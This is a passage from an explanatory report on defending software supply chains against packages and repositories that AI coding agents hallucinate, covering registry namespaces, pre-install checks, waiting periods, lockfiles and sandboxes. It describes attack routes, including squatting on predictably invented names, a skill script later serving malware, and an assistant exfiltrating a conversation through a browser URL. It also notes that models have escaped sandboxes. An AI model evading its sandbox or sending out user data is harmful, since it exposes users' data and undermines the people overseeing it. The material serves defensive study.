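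Lev favors organizations that pay, because PyPI is short of staff and their fees would fund reviewers. At one point during the discussion, 9,800 requests for organization accounts were waiting. One opponent in the *PEP 752* debate objected that the plan would place corporations above volunteers and add to the administrators' work. The plan would also leave most small projects unprotected, even though models can invent an extension for a small project as easily as for a large one.

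*Packaging PEPs*, the official index of Python Enhancement Proposals on packaging, lists PEP 752 as accepted, so registries may not have implemented it yet. PEP 755 is still a draft. PyPI therefore has an agreed standard for reserved prefixes but no agreed policy on who may reserve one.

The new Python Packaging Council may affect what happens next. The Python Software Foundation's *Packaging Council Inaugural Election Dates* (2026) describes a council with broad authority over packaging specifications, and the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Python Packaging Council Election Results!* (2026) named its first five members in September. But PEP 755 is a policy for one registry, so it may fall outside the council's authority.

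### Invented names inside an owned scope

The best evidence that namespaces protect against invented names comes from Ember, a JavaScript framework for building websites. Four of the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented are in the `@ember` scope, so no outsider can register them.

The models apparently made a reasonable mistake with these names, applying npm's naming convention where it doesn't hold. Ember programs correctly import modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look exactly like scoped npm packages. But Ember ships those modules only inside its main package, so an instruction to install one separately fails.

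Four of the 104 names are in the `@ember` scope, and they account for 148 of the 209 times the models mentioned any of the 16 shared npm names. One scope therefore made 71% of those mentions harmless. Ember did this without a list of invented names, and the scope also covers any other `@ember` name that a future model might invent. Across the whole set, the scope made only about 5% of mentions harmless, because most of the shared names are on PyPI, which has no scopes.

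The protection worked because all five models got the owner right and only the rest of the name wrong. If they had also invented the scope, an attacker could have claimed it by signing up to npm under that name.

### When the model guesses the owner

GitHub has had namespaces from the start, so nobody can create a repository in another person's account. But Spira and colleagues found that models often don't know whose account to use when a user asks them to clone (download a copy of) a project by name alone. The project librepods, for example, belongs to the account `kavishdevar`, whose name has no obvious connection to the project's.

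Spira and colleagues chose ten repositories created in 2025 that were trending on GitHub. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a command to clone each one, 100 times per model. On average, 92.4% of the answers gave the wrong address, although the same models rarely made this mistake with older, famous repositories. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and repository, the model never gave the right owner.

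Only some of those wrong addresses are open to an attacker. In 27% of the 6,000 answers, the owner didn't exist on GitHub, so anyone could have opened an account under that name and created the repository. Many other answers named a real account that had nothing to do with the project. An outsider can't take over such an account, but its holder could create a repository with the expected name. If the account already has a repository with that name, the user gets the wrong code. A few answers contained only a placeholder such as "username".

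The guesses also repeat. In 26 of the 60 combinations, a single address made up more than half of the answers. Models from all three companies often used the project's own name as the owner, in 10% to 47% of the addresses depending on the model. Both defenders and attackers can predict these guesses without querying a model.

Finished products make the same mistake. Spira and colleagues gave Google's coding agent Gemini CLI 500 requests to clone the same ten repositories. In 26% of the trials, it produced an address that an outsider could claim, and in only 10.6% did it produce the correct one. In about 43%, it gave no usable address.

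### Add-ons on ClawHub

ClawHub hosts more than 56,000 add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Each add-on has a title for people to read, which other add-ons can share, and a short, unique identifier for installation. ClawHub also records each add-on's owner, but an installation request can use the identifier alone, so the ownership record offers no protection if the assistant gets the identifier wrong.

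Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 add-ons by title, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials, OpenClaw chose an identifier that nobody had registered before the study. It chose the correct one in the other 13.

One cause is that the assistant drops words from an add-on's title. Asked for "skill vetter", whose identifier is `skill-vetter`, it looked for `vetter`. ClawHub calls its add-ons "skills", and the installation guide the assistant reads before each request uses the word throughout. Spira and colleagues think the model therefore treats "skill" as part of the instruction, not part of the name. The assistant dropped "install" from another title in nine of ten trials but kept "setup" in a third in eight of ten. Across the seven add-ons used to test this problem, 60 of 70 trials ended in an unregistered identifier.

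The other cause is that many titles don't match their identifiers. For example, the add-on titled "DuckDuckGo Web Search" has the identifier `ddg-web-search`. A user who copies the title from the catalogue never sees that identifier, and the assistant builds one from the title instead. This happened in 67 of 70 trials with seven such add-ons.

The total of 127 doesn't measure how often installation fails on ClawHub as a whole. Spira and colleagues picked the 14 add-ons because their names had features that seemed likely to cause trouble, and most add-ons may have simpler names. But they included `skill-vetter`, the second most downloaded add-on on the site, with 212,000 installations. The four models that the team tried in OpenClaw never found it in 40 trials. They chose `vetter` in 38 and a different registered add-on in the other two.

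Changing the assistant didn't solve the problem either. Spira and colleagues tried three of the add-ons in OpenClaw and two related assistants, all running on the same model, and 85 of 90 trials ended in an unregistered identifier.

### Unique names or more namespaces

Spira and colleagues list globally unique names among the measures that platforms could take. They suggest that GitHub could either remove owners from its addresses or keep them but forbid anyone to reuse an existing repository's name under another account. PyPI's developers are moving in the opposite direction, by adding owners to a registry where every name is already unique.

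The two approaches deal with different errors. The table shows what happens to an address that leads nowhere, depending on which part the model got wrong.

| Part the model gets wrong | Owners, repeated names allowed (GitHub) | Unique names, no owners (PyPI today) | Owners and unique names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | Outsider can claim it if the account name is free | Error can't occur | "Not found" |
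| Project name only | "Not found" | Outsider can claim it | "Not found" |
| Both | Outsider can claim it if the account name is free | Outsider can claim it | Outsider can claim it if the account name is free |

Keeping the owner in each repository's full name and also requiring the repository name itself to be unique would stop the most errors, but it would place a heavy burden on honest users. Developers who want to contribute to a project on GitHub usually make a fork, a copy of the repository in their own account, and forks normally keep the original's name. A strict rule would make every contributor choose a new name for their fork. If GitHub exempted forks, an attacker could fork a popular project into the account that models wrongly guess is its owner, then add malicious files to the copy.

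Unrelated projects also share names. Many programmers keep their personal settings in a repository called `dotfiles`, and only one of them could use that name under the rule. If GitHub let existing duplicates keep their names, today's ambiguity would remain, but forcing all but one to change would break links and scripts that depend on the old names. People would also have a reason to squat on repository names, because taking one would stop everyone else from using it. GitHub would need rules like PyPI's for deciding who should get a name.

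ClawHub's unique identifiers did not stop the assistants from requesting unregistered ones. A unique name prevents confusion between two existing projects, but an attacker can still register a name that no project has.

Adding namespaces would also be disruptive. Lev and Potiuk rejected npm-style scopes for PyPI partly because users would have to distinguish `@foo/bar` from `foo-bar`. Package managers, security scanners and code editors would all need updates, and a company that changed its name would in effect rename all its packages. Scopes would also give models another part of the name to get wrong, and for years most of their training text would still contain the old names.

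Reserved prefixes avoid most of this disruption but show ownership less clearly. A package called `foo-bar-baz` could be `bar-baz` from the owner of `foo`, `baz` from the owner of `foo-bar`, or an ordinary package that belongs to neither. A developer in the *PEP 752* debate suggested starting all reserved names with a fixed word so that anyone could recognize them. Lev doubted that companies and projects would rename their packages to fit, and *PEP 752* now lists the idea as rejected. Prefixes can also inconvenience individuals who have published several packages with the same first word, because an organization may reserve that word for future packages.

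Prefixes would help PyPI more than unique names would help GitHub. A prefix affects only new packages from outsiders, while a unique-name rule would disrupt millions of legitimate users. GitHub could instead adopt a narrower rule that refuses new account names matching the name of a popular repository. This would stop outsiders from claiming the account name that models most predictably invent, without affecting forks or existing projects. Some people would not get the account name they wanted, and attackers could still claim less predictable invented names.

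### Getting the owner right

A namespace helps only if the user or agent already has the owner's correct name or gets it from a trusted lookup. A participant in the first *PEP 752* thread made the same point about prefixes, saying they protect users who "can at least type the first word correctly". The models gave the right owner for Ember, a well-known framework, but seldom for new GitHub projects.

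Users who can check who published a package still need to know who should have published it. The developer who objected to domains in the *PEP 752* discussion raised this problem with every such scheme, comparing it to digital signatures, where a user first has to know which keys to trust. PEP 752 would let a program check whether a package comes from the holder of its prefix, but an attacker's packages would pass if the attacker had obtained their own prefix. PyPI's review of applicants would make getting a prefix harder, but npm gives a scope to anyone who signs up.

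A web search before cloning corrects most wrong owners on GitHub, but it can't always show which of two projects with the same name the user meant. When users phrased the request as a question, the models still gave a wrong address for one repository in about half the trials because it shared its name with another project.

ClawHub's own search can fail too. Three of the add-ons in the study had Chinese documentation, and none of them appeared in the top ten results for a request in English. The ranking also uses descriptions that publishers write, so an attacker can influence it. Searching by exact title isn't safe either, because two add-ons can have the same title. A link from the project's own website or a company's list of approved packages is harder to manipulate. If a user copies the full address from there, including the owner, the model doesn't have to guess any of it.

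Even a correct record of owners needs updating. One participant in the *PEP 752* discussion asked what would happen if a start-up reserved a prefix and then went out of business without transferring it. If the prefix stayed reserved, nobody could publish new packages under it. If the registry released it, as Lev and Potiuk recommend for prefixes that no longer have an owner, another organization could take it over, and models would keep recommending packages under it as if the start-up still owned it.

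## Checks before installation and sandboxes around the agent

Whatever rules registries use to assign names, agents will sometimes request a package name that an attacker holds. Before installing a package, a person or program can check whether its name exists, whether it is the right package, how long it has been public and whether anyone has approved it. If a malicious package passes these checks, the harm depends on what its code can access.

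### Whether the name exists

The simplest check looks up the package name in the registry and blocks the installation if the name isn't there. This stops only installations that would have failed anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, their package passes the check.

The check is still useful for catching mistakes early, as long as the agent doesn't respond to a failed check by guessing again. Suppose that, for a hard request, each guess has a 50% chance of being the right package, a 49% chance of being unregistered and a 1% chance of being an attacker's package. An agent that stops after one guess installs the attacker's package 1% of the time. An agent that keeps guessing until something installs ends up with the attacker's package about 2% of the time (1 in 51).

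A successful lookup also proves little because so many names are taken. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) collected a month of install commands from their own coding agents. The 121 commands contained 34 different names, and the only one missing from the registries belonged to a tool that Schipper had written but never published. An early version of Schipper's script wrongly extracted the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" as package names, and all three were registered.

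### Whether it is the right package

*Names Can Hurt*, by Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu, tests a second check for names that exist. Their program extracts package names from the import statements and install commands in a model's code and looks each one up on PyPI. If a name exists, a classifier uses ten features of the name and its PyPI record to judge whether the package looks genuine. When the program flags a name, the model writes the code again, and after repeated failures a larger model takes over.

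The program flagged 179 of 823 names, counting repeats, and 90 of the flagged names were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these 90 as squats or low-quality lookalikes, and conclude that an existence check alone would miss half of the problem.

Many of the 90 flags did not involve attacks. Schipper looked up four of the names and found old packages. `tabula`, last released in 2012, formats text tables, while developers who want to extract tables from PDF files need `tabula-py`. The `haystack` package searches a program's memory and dates from 2017, and the only release of `faiss` is from 2019. `pil`, which accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, has also been dormant for years. These packages are too old for their creators to have chosen the names to exploit today's coding models.

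Some of the flagged code was probably correct, too. Python programs import the image library Pillow as `PIL`, and `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` are also the correct import names of well-known libraries. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags. The program has a list of 24 import names that differ from their package names, but uses it only when PyPI has no package under the import name. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise an attacker could register an import name and the list would clear it, but it causes false alarms wherever an old package has the same name. The warning would be right if an agent then ran `pip install pil`.

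Raj and Sahu ran the full pipeline on 300 prompts, 105 of which they had designed to provoke invented names. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced code without flagged names for 186 prompts on the first try and 28 more on a retry. Llama 3.3 70B then fixed another 14, which brought the total to 228, or 76%. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 prompts it received, often by inventing the same names. Raj and Sahu recommend a second model from a different family, but haven't tested one.

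The 76% measures how often the pipeline accepted the code, not how often the code was safe. A correct import counts as a failure if the classifier flags it, and a malicious package would count as a success if the classifier missed it. The result also depends heavily on the prompts. The small model ran out of retries on none of the data engineering tasks but on 73% of the prompts in the hardest group.

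The number of maintainers listed for a package and whether its record links to GitHub together account for 82% of the classifier's signal. A one-line rule that flags packages with no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did as well as the full classifier. The rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98 on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. These scores are based on only 2 to 12 invented names per model.

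An attacker can easily add a GitHub link, and a squatter who prepares a convincing record could probably get past the classifier. Raj and Sahu did not test it against anyone who tried. The maintainer count is also unreliable, because PyPI's public interface doesn't usually show it. Legitimate new packages may look suspicious for months. The classifier is therefore most useful for catching careless squatters and steering agents away from abandoned packages.

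### Searching before fetching

An agent can look up the right name instead of judging one that a model has guessed. Spira and colleagues studied this with Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, using three models, five repositories and several ways of asking it to clone them. When the agent searched the web first, 877 of 939 repository addresses (93.4%) were correct, but without a search, 438 of 442 (99.1%) were wrong.

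The agent decided when to search, so the two groups of requests were not identical, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain much of it. Overall, 36% of the addresses were wrong. If the agent had always searched, and the extra searches had worked as well as the others, about 7% would have been wrong.

Users can't reliably get a model to search by changing how they word a request. When asked just to clone the repository librepods, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 nearly always searched, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print a command for cloning it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT-5.2 in none. For every type of wording, at least one model gave wrong addresses more than half the time.

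The error rate depends on the application as well as the model. On ten recent repositories, four models in Cursor CLI searched in 59% to 99% of runs and got 1.5% to 8% of the addresses wrong. Google's Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of runs and got 82% of the addresses wrong.

Spira and colleagues recommend changing the tool that fetches repositories so that it won't run until the agent has searched. This would work with any model and any wording. A search counts as a model-side defence because, like retrieval, it changes what the model writes, but an application's developer can enforce it without retraining the model. The search requirement stops an attacker who relies on the model's guess, but not one whose page ranks first in the search results.

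### How long the package has been public

Many package managers can refuse any version that has been public for less than a set time, often between one and seven days. This gives security companies and registries time to find malware. According to *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”*, the vast majority of malicious uploads to PyPI are detected and removed within hours. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks. Eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of the ten.

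*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) attributes the spread of waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 to a different threat, malicious updates, in which an attacker takes over a package people already use. Many people watch popular packages, but a new package with an invented name has few users, so its malware may take longer to find.

The benefit of waiting depends on that detection time. If the registry removes a malicious package after two days, a seven-day wait prevents every installation. If removal takes 30 days and requests arrive evenly, the wait prevents only 23% of installations.

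A squatter can also register a name early, publish something harmless and add malware months later. The waiting period applies to each version, so it starts again when the malicious version comes out. Attackers can't get around this by adding malware to an old release, because PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement by Seth Larson quoted in Willison (2026). The wait doesn't protect against malware that has gone unnoticed for longer than the waiting period.

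Support has spread quickly, but several languages still lack it. The table draws on Nesbitt's survey and on release dates that Robert checked in the npm registry.

| Package manager | Language | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | Since September 2025; one day by default since April 2026 |
| Yarn | JavaScript | Since September 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | Since February 2026; off by default |
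| uv | Python | Fixed dates from early on; a number of days since December 2025 |
| pip | Python | Fixed dates since January 2026; a number of days since version 26.1 |
| Bundler | Ruby | Since June 2026 |
| Cargo | Rust | In test versions only |
| Go, Composer, pub | Go, PHP, Dart | Under discussion |
| Maven, Gradle | Java | Nesbitt found no proposal |

Some organizations set their own minimum. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* tells developers to configure Yarn with a three-day wait.

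When a version of an established package is newer than the waiting period allows, the package manager can install an older one. Willison (2026) demonstrated this with a tool whose version 0.31 was three days old. With a four-day wait, pip installed version 0.30. A package that an attacker registered an hour ago has no older version, so the installation fails under a strict waiting period, as it would if the name were unregistered.

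pnpm's default setting is not strict. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, announced that pnpm would not install versions less than a day old. But the release notes for pnpm 11.1.3 explain that, by default, if pnpm selects a version that is too new, it adds the version to a list of exceptions and installs it anyway. The default therefore gives little protection in the case that matters most for invented names. If users set the waiting period themselves, even to the same 24 hours, strict mode turns on. pnpm then asks for approval in an interactive terminal and cancels the installation everywhere else.

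Tools that update existing dependencies have waiting periods too. GitHub says its update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version. The wait doesn't help when an agent adds a package to a project for the first time, which is how an invented name usually gets in.

Package managers can also check the evidence of where a package came from. pnpm has an optional setting that blocks a new version if it has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones. This can expose an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's password, but not a squatter who has controlled the package from the start, because there is no stronger earlier evidence for comparison.

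### Lockfiles

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, including the packages those packages need. Later installations use the same versions until someone updates the file. When Willison tried pip's new lock command on two tools, it produced a 519-line file.

Lockfiles stop an attacker who publishes a malicious version after the project has chosen a safe one. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the security company SafeDep demonstrated such an attack. A script in an agent add-on named a package without specifying a version. When reviewers checked the script, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. The attacker could later publish malware under that name, and the next run would install it without any change to the add-on.

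Locking the version would have prevented this. It would also have revealed an invented name, because a package manager can't lock a package that doesn't exist.

A lockfile doesn't help if the project already depends on the attacker's package when someone creates the file, because the file records the malicious version and everyone who works on the project installs it. pnpm reduces this risk by checking the age of locked versions again before it downloads them. Bundler exempts locked versions from its waiting period so that existing projects keep working.

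### Whether someone has approved it

Approved lists block packages by default and allow only those that someone has accepted. An attacker who registers an invented name gains nothing unless a reviewer adds that name to the list.

Linux distributions have long worked in a similar way. Nesbitt explains that a package on npm or PyPI becomes available worldwide within seconds of its upload, while Debian, Fedora and the macOS package manager Homebrew put their own maintainers or review processes between the author and the user. Registering an invented name on PyPI therefore doesn't get it into Debian.

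A company can get similar protection from a private mirror, its own registry with copies of approved packages. The mirror has to refuse unknown names, because an attacker's package will get through if the mirror automatically fetches missing packages from the public registry. Companies that use several registries also need to specify which one each package comes from. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains how to record this in the lockfile to prevent dependency confusion, where another registry substitutes a package with the same name and version.

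The main drawback of reviewing installations is the time it takes. The security company Bloom Security found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and nearly 350 on a developer's (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). A developer who had to approve each installation would face about 17 requests every working day.

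A shared list of approved packages requires far fewer decisions than approving each install command, because agents install the same packages repeatedly. Schipper's 121 install commands contained only 34 names, and colleagues working on the same project would probably share many of them. But an approved package can turn malicious in a later version, so the list should specify versions or be combined with lockfiles. Reviewers can also approve a squatter's package by mistake if it works and its name looks right.

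### What the code can reach

If a malicious package passes every check, the next chance to limit the damage is when its code runs. npm used to run a package's install scripts automatically, but version 12, released in July 2026, does not, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how developers now approve scripts package by package and store the approvals with the project. pnpm made a similar change in January 2025.

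This stops attackers who need their code to run during installation, but not those who put it in the part of the package that the program imports. An agent with permission to run any command could also approve the scripts itself.

A sandbox limits what code can do, no matter how the code was started. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent. Commands can read and write files in the current project folder but can't change files elsewhere. Their internet traffic must go through a proxy, a separate program that controls which sites they can reach. The operating system enforces these limits on the commands and on any program they start, including a package's install script.

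Sandboxes also reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. This figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stops. Removing those prompts may only slightly weaken protection against invented names, since a user who doesn't know the right package name can't tell that the agent has it wrong.

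Other coding tools have made similar choices. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, its agent runs sandboxed commands automatically but without network access. By default, the sandbox in the code editor Zed blocks network requests and any changes to files outside the project.

Blocking the network completely also prevents the agent from downloading packages, so users have to make exceptions. Claude Code's cloud version permits access to GitHub by default, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide. An agent that guesses the wrong repository owner can therefore still download an attacker's repository. Permitted connections can also carry data out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures involving such connections led Anthropic to revise its designs.

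Partial limits may only change the route an attack takes. ZeroClaw, one of the assistants Spira and colleagues tested, blocks a common command for sending data over the internet. In their test, it opened the user's browser instead and sent out the conversation through a web address. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers that separate them from the rest of the computer, but malicious code still ran there in every trial. The developers replied that they expected this because their design protects the host machine, not the data the agent can already use.

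Credentials therefore need separate protection. Cloudflare offers sandboxes in which a proxy adds the password or access token to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so malicious code inside can't steal it. While that code is running, it can still send requests through the proxy and use whatever access the credential gives.

A sandbox can also fail without the user noticing. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agents' built-in sandboxes may switch off silently inside a container if they lack the system features they need. They may also fail to protect environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens. Claude Code has a setting that makes it stop with an error when its sandbox is unavailable.

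Anthropic acknowledges that models have sometimes escaped sandboxes, and more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions. The company still relies on fixed limits. According to InfoQ, it argues that an agent's safety depends on restricting its access to files and the network and the environment where it runs code, not only on permission prompts or safeguards in the model.

### Malicious code in the finished product

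Even a perfect sandbox protects only the machine where the agent works. Suppose an agent adds an attacker's package to a web application inside a sandbox with no access to passwords or customer data. The package does no damage there, the application passes its tests and the company releases it. The package then runs on the company's servers, where it can reach customer data.

To prevent this, the team has to check new dependencies before it accepts the agent's changes. Nesbitt mentions a StepSecurity tool that can reject changes to a GitHub project if they add recently published npm packages. The tool would miss an older malicious package, so a reviewer still has to confirm that each new dependency is the one the project needs.

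## How long each defence lasts as models change

A reviewer who checks new dependencies doesn't need to know which model suggested them. Other defences rest on the mistakes of particular models, and AI companies replace their models every few months. Durability here means the share of a defence's original protection that remains after a new model replaces the old one, if nobody does any further work:

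durability = protection with the new model ÷ protection with the old model

Protection is the share of requests for invented names that the defence makes harmless. If a block list covers 40% of those requests with the old model and 30% with the new one, its durability is 75%. A list that covers 2% with both models has a durability of 100% but is still a poor defence.

### Lists of errors

How long a defence lasts depends mainly on whether it relies on a list of particular errors. Blocked names, defensive registrations and watch lists all rely on one, as do most changes to a model's weights. For BOUND, Liu and colleagues take the invented names from the model's own answers. Adaptive Unlearning has to keep updating its list during training because, as Spracklen and colleagues explain, the invented names and the prompts that provoke them shift as the weights change.

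PackMonitor also works on the model's output, but it uses a list of valid packages rather than a list of errors. Liu and colleagues ran it on five models without training any of them. To use it on a new model, an operator only needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which customers who reach a model through a company's servers usually lack. The list of valid packages still needs updating when the registry changes, but not when the model does.

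| Defence | Relies on a list of errors | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or held names, watch lists | Yes | It invents names that are not on the list |
| Unlearning, model editing | Yes | Its weights lack the correction |
| Similarity rules | No | Its mistakes may follow other patterns |
| Namespaces | No | It may get the owner wrong more or less often |
| PackMonitor | No | None, if the operator controls token choice |
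| Search before fetching | No | None if the tool enforces the search; otherwise it may search less |
| Waiting periods, approved lists, lockfiles | No | None |
| Sandboxes | No | A more capable model may find more ways around the limits |

The package classifier in *Names Can Hurt* shows how well a defence can carry over to other models when it doesn't depend on how a particular model behaves. Raj and Sahu trained a separate classifier on the package names from each of seven models, then tested every classifier on names from all seven. The F1 scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, and classifiers did no better on names from the model they were trained on than on names from the others. The samples were very small, but the result makes sense because the classifier relies mostly on a package's PyPI record.

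That classifier also goes out of date because it compares names with a fixed list of 15,000 popular packages and can't detect when a package it treats as safe changes owner. Raj and Sahu suggest refreshing the list every month and retraining the classifier every quarter, but they have not built either into the system.

### How far one model's list covers another

Churilov compares pairs of models by Jaccard similarity, the number of names that both models invented divided by the number that at least one of them invented. The average across the ten pairs is 0.219.

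A defender would rather know how much of the new model's list the old one covers. If each list has n names and they share s of them, there are 2n − s different names in total, so J = s ÷ (2n − s). Solving for the shared part of one list gives:

coverage = s ÷ n = 2J ÷ (1 + J)

At the average similarity, reserving every name that one model invents would therefore cover about 36% of the names the other invents. The real lists differ in length, so the coverage figures below are approximate.

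| Pair of models | Jaccard similarity | Coverage if the lists were equally long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (lowest) | 0.173 | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.176 | 30% |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.219 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini (highest) | 0.342 | 51% |

These figures probably understate how durable lists are. Each model answered each prompt only once, and a second run would also have produced some different names. Churilov doesn't report how similar two runs of the same model would be, so it is unclear how much of the gap between models is due to chance. Sonnet also returned no usable code for 18.77% of the prompts, compared with 1.27% for Haiku, so Haiku could invent names on many prompts where Sonnet couldn't.

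The calculation also gives equal weight to a name that a model wrote once and one it wrote 50 times. The 104 names that all five models invented account for 42% of all invented mentions, so any one model's full list would cover, on average, at least 42% of another model's mentions.

A much shorter list would do almost as well. Besides the 104 names that all five models invented, Churilov counts 128 that exactly four invented. If a defender studied four of the models and blocked only the names that all four invent, the list would have about 130 names, averaged over the five possible choices of four models (104 + 128 ÷ 5). The fifth model, whose output the defender has not seen, invents 104 of them (80%), and those 104 account for about 42% of its mentions. By comparison, the full list for Haiku alone has 605 names.

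The short list's durability would be about 80% or more, provided the names that only four models share are no more common than those that all five share. This is the best available evidence that a block list can outlast the models it came from. However, all five models were in use at the same time. A model released a year later, with newer training data, could differ more from them than they do from each other. No study appears to have compared the names a model invents with those its direct successor invents.

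### Why models share names

Churilov proposes two causes for the shared names. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by its module name or an informal name. Models also extend naming conventions too far, as they did with Ember's modules. Both causes lead different companies' models to the same wrong names, so Churilov concludes that further training at one company does not remove them.

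Training one company's model not to invent names doesn't stop other companies' models from inventing them. The company's own next model may also invent them, because it will learn from the same tutorials, unless the company repeats the correction. Nobody has tested this. Churilov also cannot tell whether the names invented by DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap so much because the models share training data or because they developed similar naming habits separately.

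Two models from one company don't necessarily make the same mistakes, as the low similarity between Haiku and Sonnet shows. Raj and Sahu seem to have found the opposite with two Llama models. The larger one failed on about 84% of the prompts that the smaller one had failed on.

The two results measure different things. Raj and Sahu counted any flagged name as a failure, whether or not both models wrote the same one, and some of the flags were probably false alarms on correct imports. The 84% is a good reason not to rely on a second model from the same family as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that 84% of a block list would still apply to another model.

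### New projects and new guesses

Models make different mistakes over time partly because the things they have to name change. Spira and colleagues tested six models on five famous GitHub repositories created between 2013 and 2018 and on the ten from 2025. The models gave the wrong address in 0.9% of answers about the old repositories and 92.4% of answers about the recent ones. In 100 answers about the same repository, a model gave an average of 1.4 different addresses for an old one and 29.7 for a recent one.

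Spira and colleagues think the recent repositories were missing from the training data. Popularity could also explain the gap, since each old repository had more than 180,000 stars and the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000. But the results within the recent group support their explanation. For its two oldest repositories, which date from January and February 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 always gave the right address, and GPT-5.2 was right about one of them 98% of the time. The other four models never got either right.

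A new model's training data tends to include projects that were missing from its predecessor's, but not projects that appeared after the data ends, so the model can still get those addresses wrong. A list of wrong addresses therefore goes out of date as newer models stop producing some of the listed addresses and start producing wrong ones that aren't on it.

A rule based on a pattern should last longer. The six models produced 1,616 different addresses for the recent repositories. Of the addresses that an outsider could claim, only 18 came from more than one model. But all six models sometimes used the project's own name as the owner, in 40 of the 60 combinations of model and repository. If GitHub refused new account names that match popular repositories, the rule would cover new projects as soon as they became popular, without anyone having to query new models.

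Age makes less difference for packages. The 2024 models invented more names when a prompt concerned something that had become popular in the past year, and the gap remained when Churilov reused those prompts in 2026. The share of invented names was 3.10% for the newer Stack Overflow questions and 2.28% for the older ones. For prompts written by a language model, it was 5.44% and 4.79%. Even the newer packages had been around for about two years by then, so missing training data probably can't explain the gap. Packages that became popular later may appear in fewer tutorials.

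The programming language with more errors has also changed, from JavaScript for the 2024 models to Python for all five models in 2026. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, invented 5.13% of its Python packages and 1.67% of its JavaScript ones. A defender who focused on npm because of the 2024 results would have missed most of the names that the newer models share, since 88 of the 104 are on PyPI.

### When only the application changes

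The same model can make different mistakes after an update to the software around it. Spira and colleagues compared the January and April 2026 versions of Cursor CLI, both running Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for the librepods repository in three wordings, 20 times each. The January version rarely searched the web. It gave an address in 13 to 15 of the 20 runs for each wording, and every address was wrong.

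When the user asked the April version to clone the repository, it searched in 95% of runs, and only 5.6% of its addresses were wrong. But it gave wrong addresses 60% of the time when asked to write a command for cloning the repository, and 90% of the time when asked to print one. The update helped much less with these two wordings than with the first, which it improved greatly. Another update could undo the improvement just as easily, unless the tool that fetches repositories requires a search.

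The instructions an assistant reads can affect which names it invents as much as the software does. The assistants that shortened `skill-vetter` to `vetter` had read ClawHub's installation guide. Spira and colleagues asked six chat models for a command to install the same add-on without giving them the guide, and none wrote `vetter`. Some instead invented npm or pip packages, or web addresses. If ClawHub rewrote its guide, the assistants might invent different identifiers, and any list of reserved identifiers would then need revising even if no model had changed.

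### Corrections to the weights

A correction to a model's weights lasts as long as people use those weights. Spracklen and colleagues count this as an advantage over filters, because the corrected model keeps its lower rate of invented names wherever it runs, even if nobody there checks its output. But the correction doesn't carry over to a new model trained from scratch. The company has to apply it again, and has to collect new examples because the new model makes different mistakes.

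However, many new models are existing ones that a company has fine-tuned for a particular purpose, so some of the correction might survive. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this by editing between 100 and 10,000 facts in each model, fine-tuning it on unrelated questions, and checking whether the edits still worked.

The success rate of the edits fell by an average of 38% when fine-tuning changed all the weights, and by 29% to 30% with two lower-compute methods that train small additions to the weights. The drop varied widely between models and editing methods. With one editing method and 1,000 edits, Llama 2 gave the edited answer 93.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 50.5% after one of the lower-compute methods and 24.4% after full fine-tuning. With another editing method and the same number of edits, GPT-J gave the edited answer 99.1% of the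 time before full fine-tuning and 98.7% after.

Durability in these results ranges from 26% to almost 100%. The results come from older models with at most 8 billion parameters, and replacing one fact with another is not the same as suppressing an invented name. BOUND, like the edits Cheng and colleagues tested, makes small changes to selected parts of a model, so it may be vulnerable too. Anyone who fine-tunes a corrected model should test it again for invented names. If many have returned, repeating a BOUND edit takes only minutes of computing, but someone still has to find the new mistakes.

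### Domains that someone has to renew

A defensive domain registration can lapse, whereas a blocked name stays blocked even if the block becomes less useful as models change. Under most generic top-level domains, an owner who misses the renewal date has 30 to 45 days to renew without a penalty, then 30 days to recover the domain. After a final five-day wait, anyone can register it.

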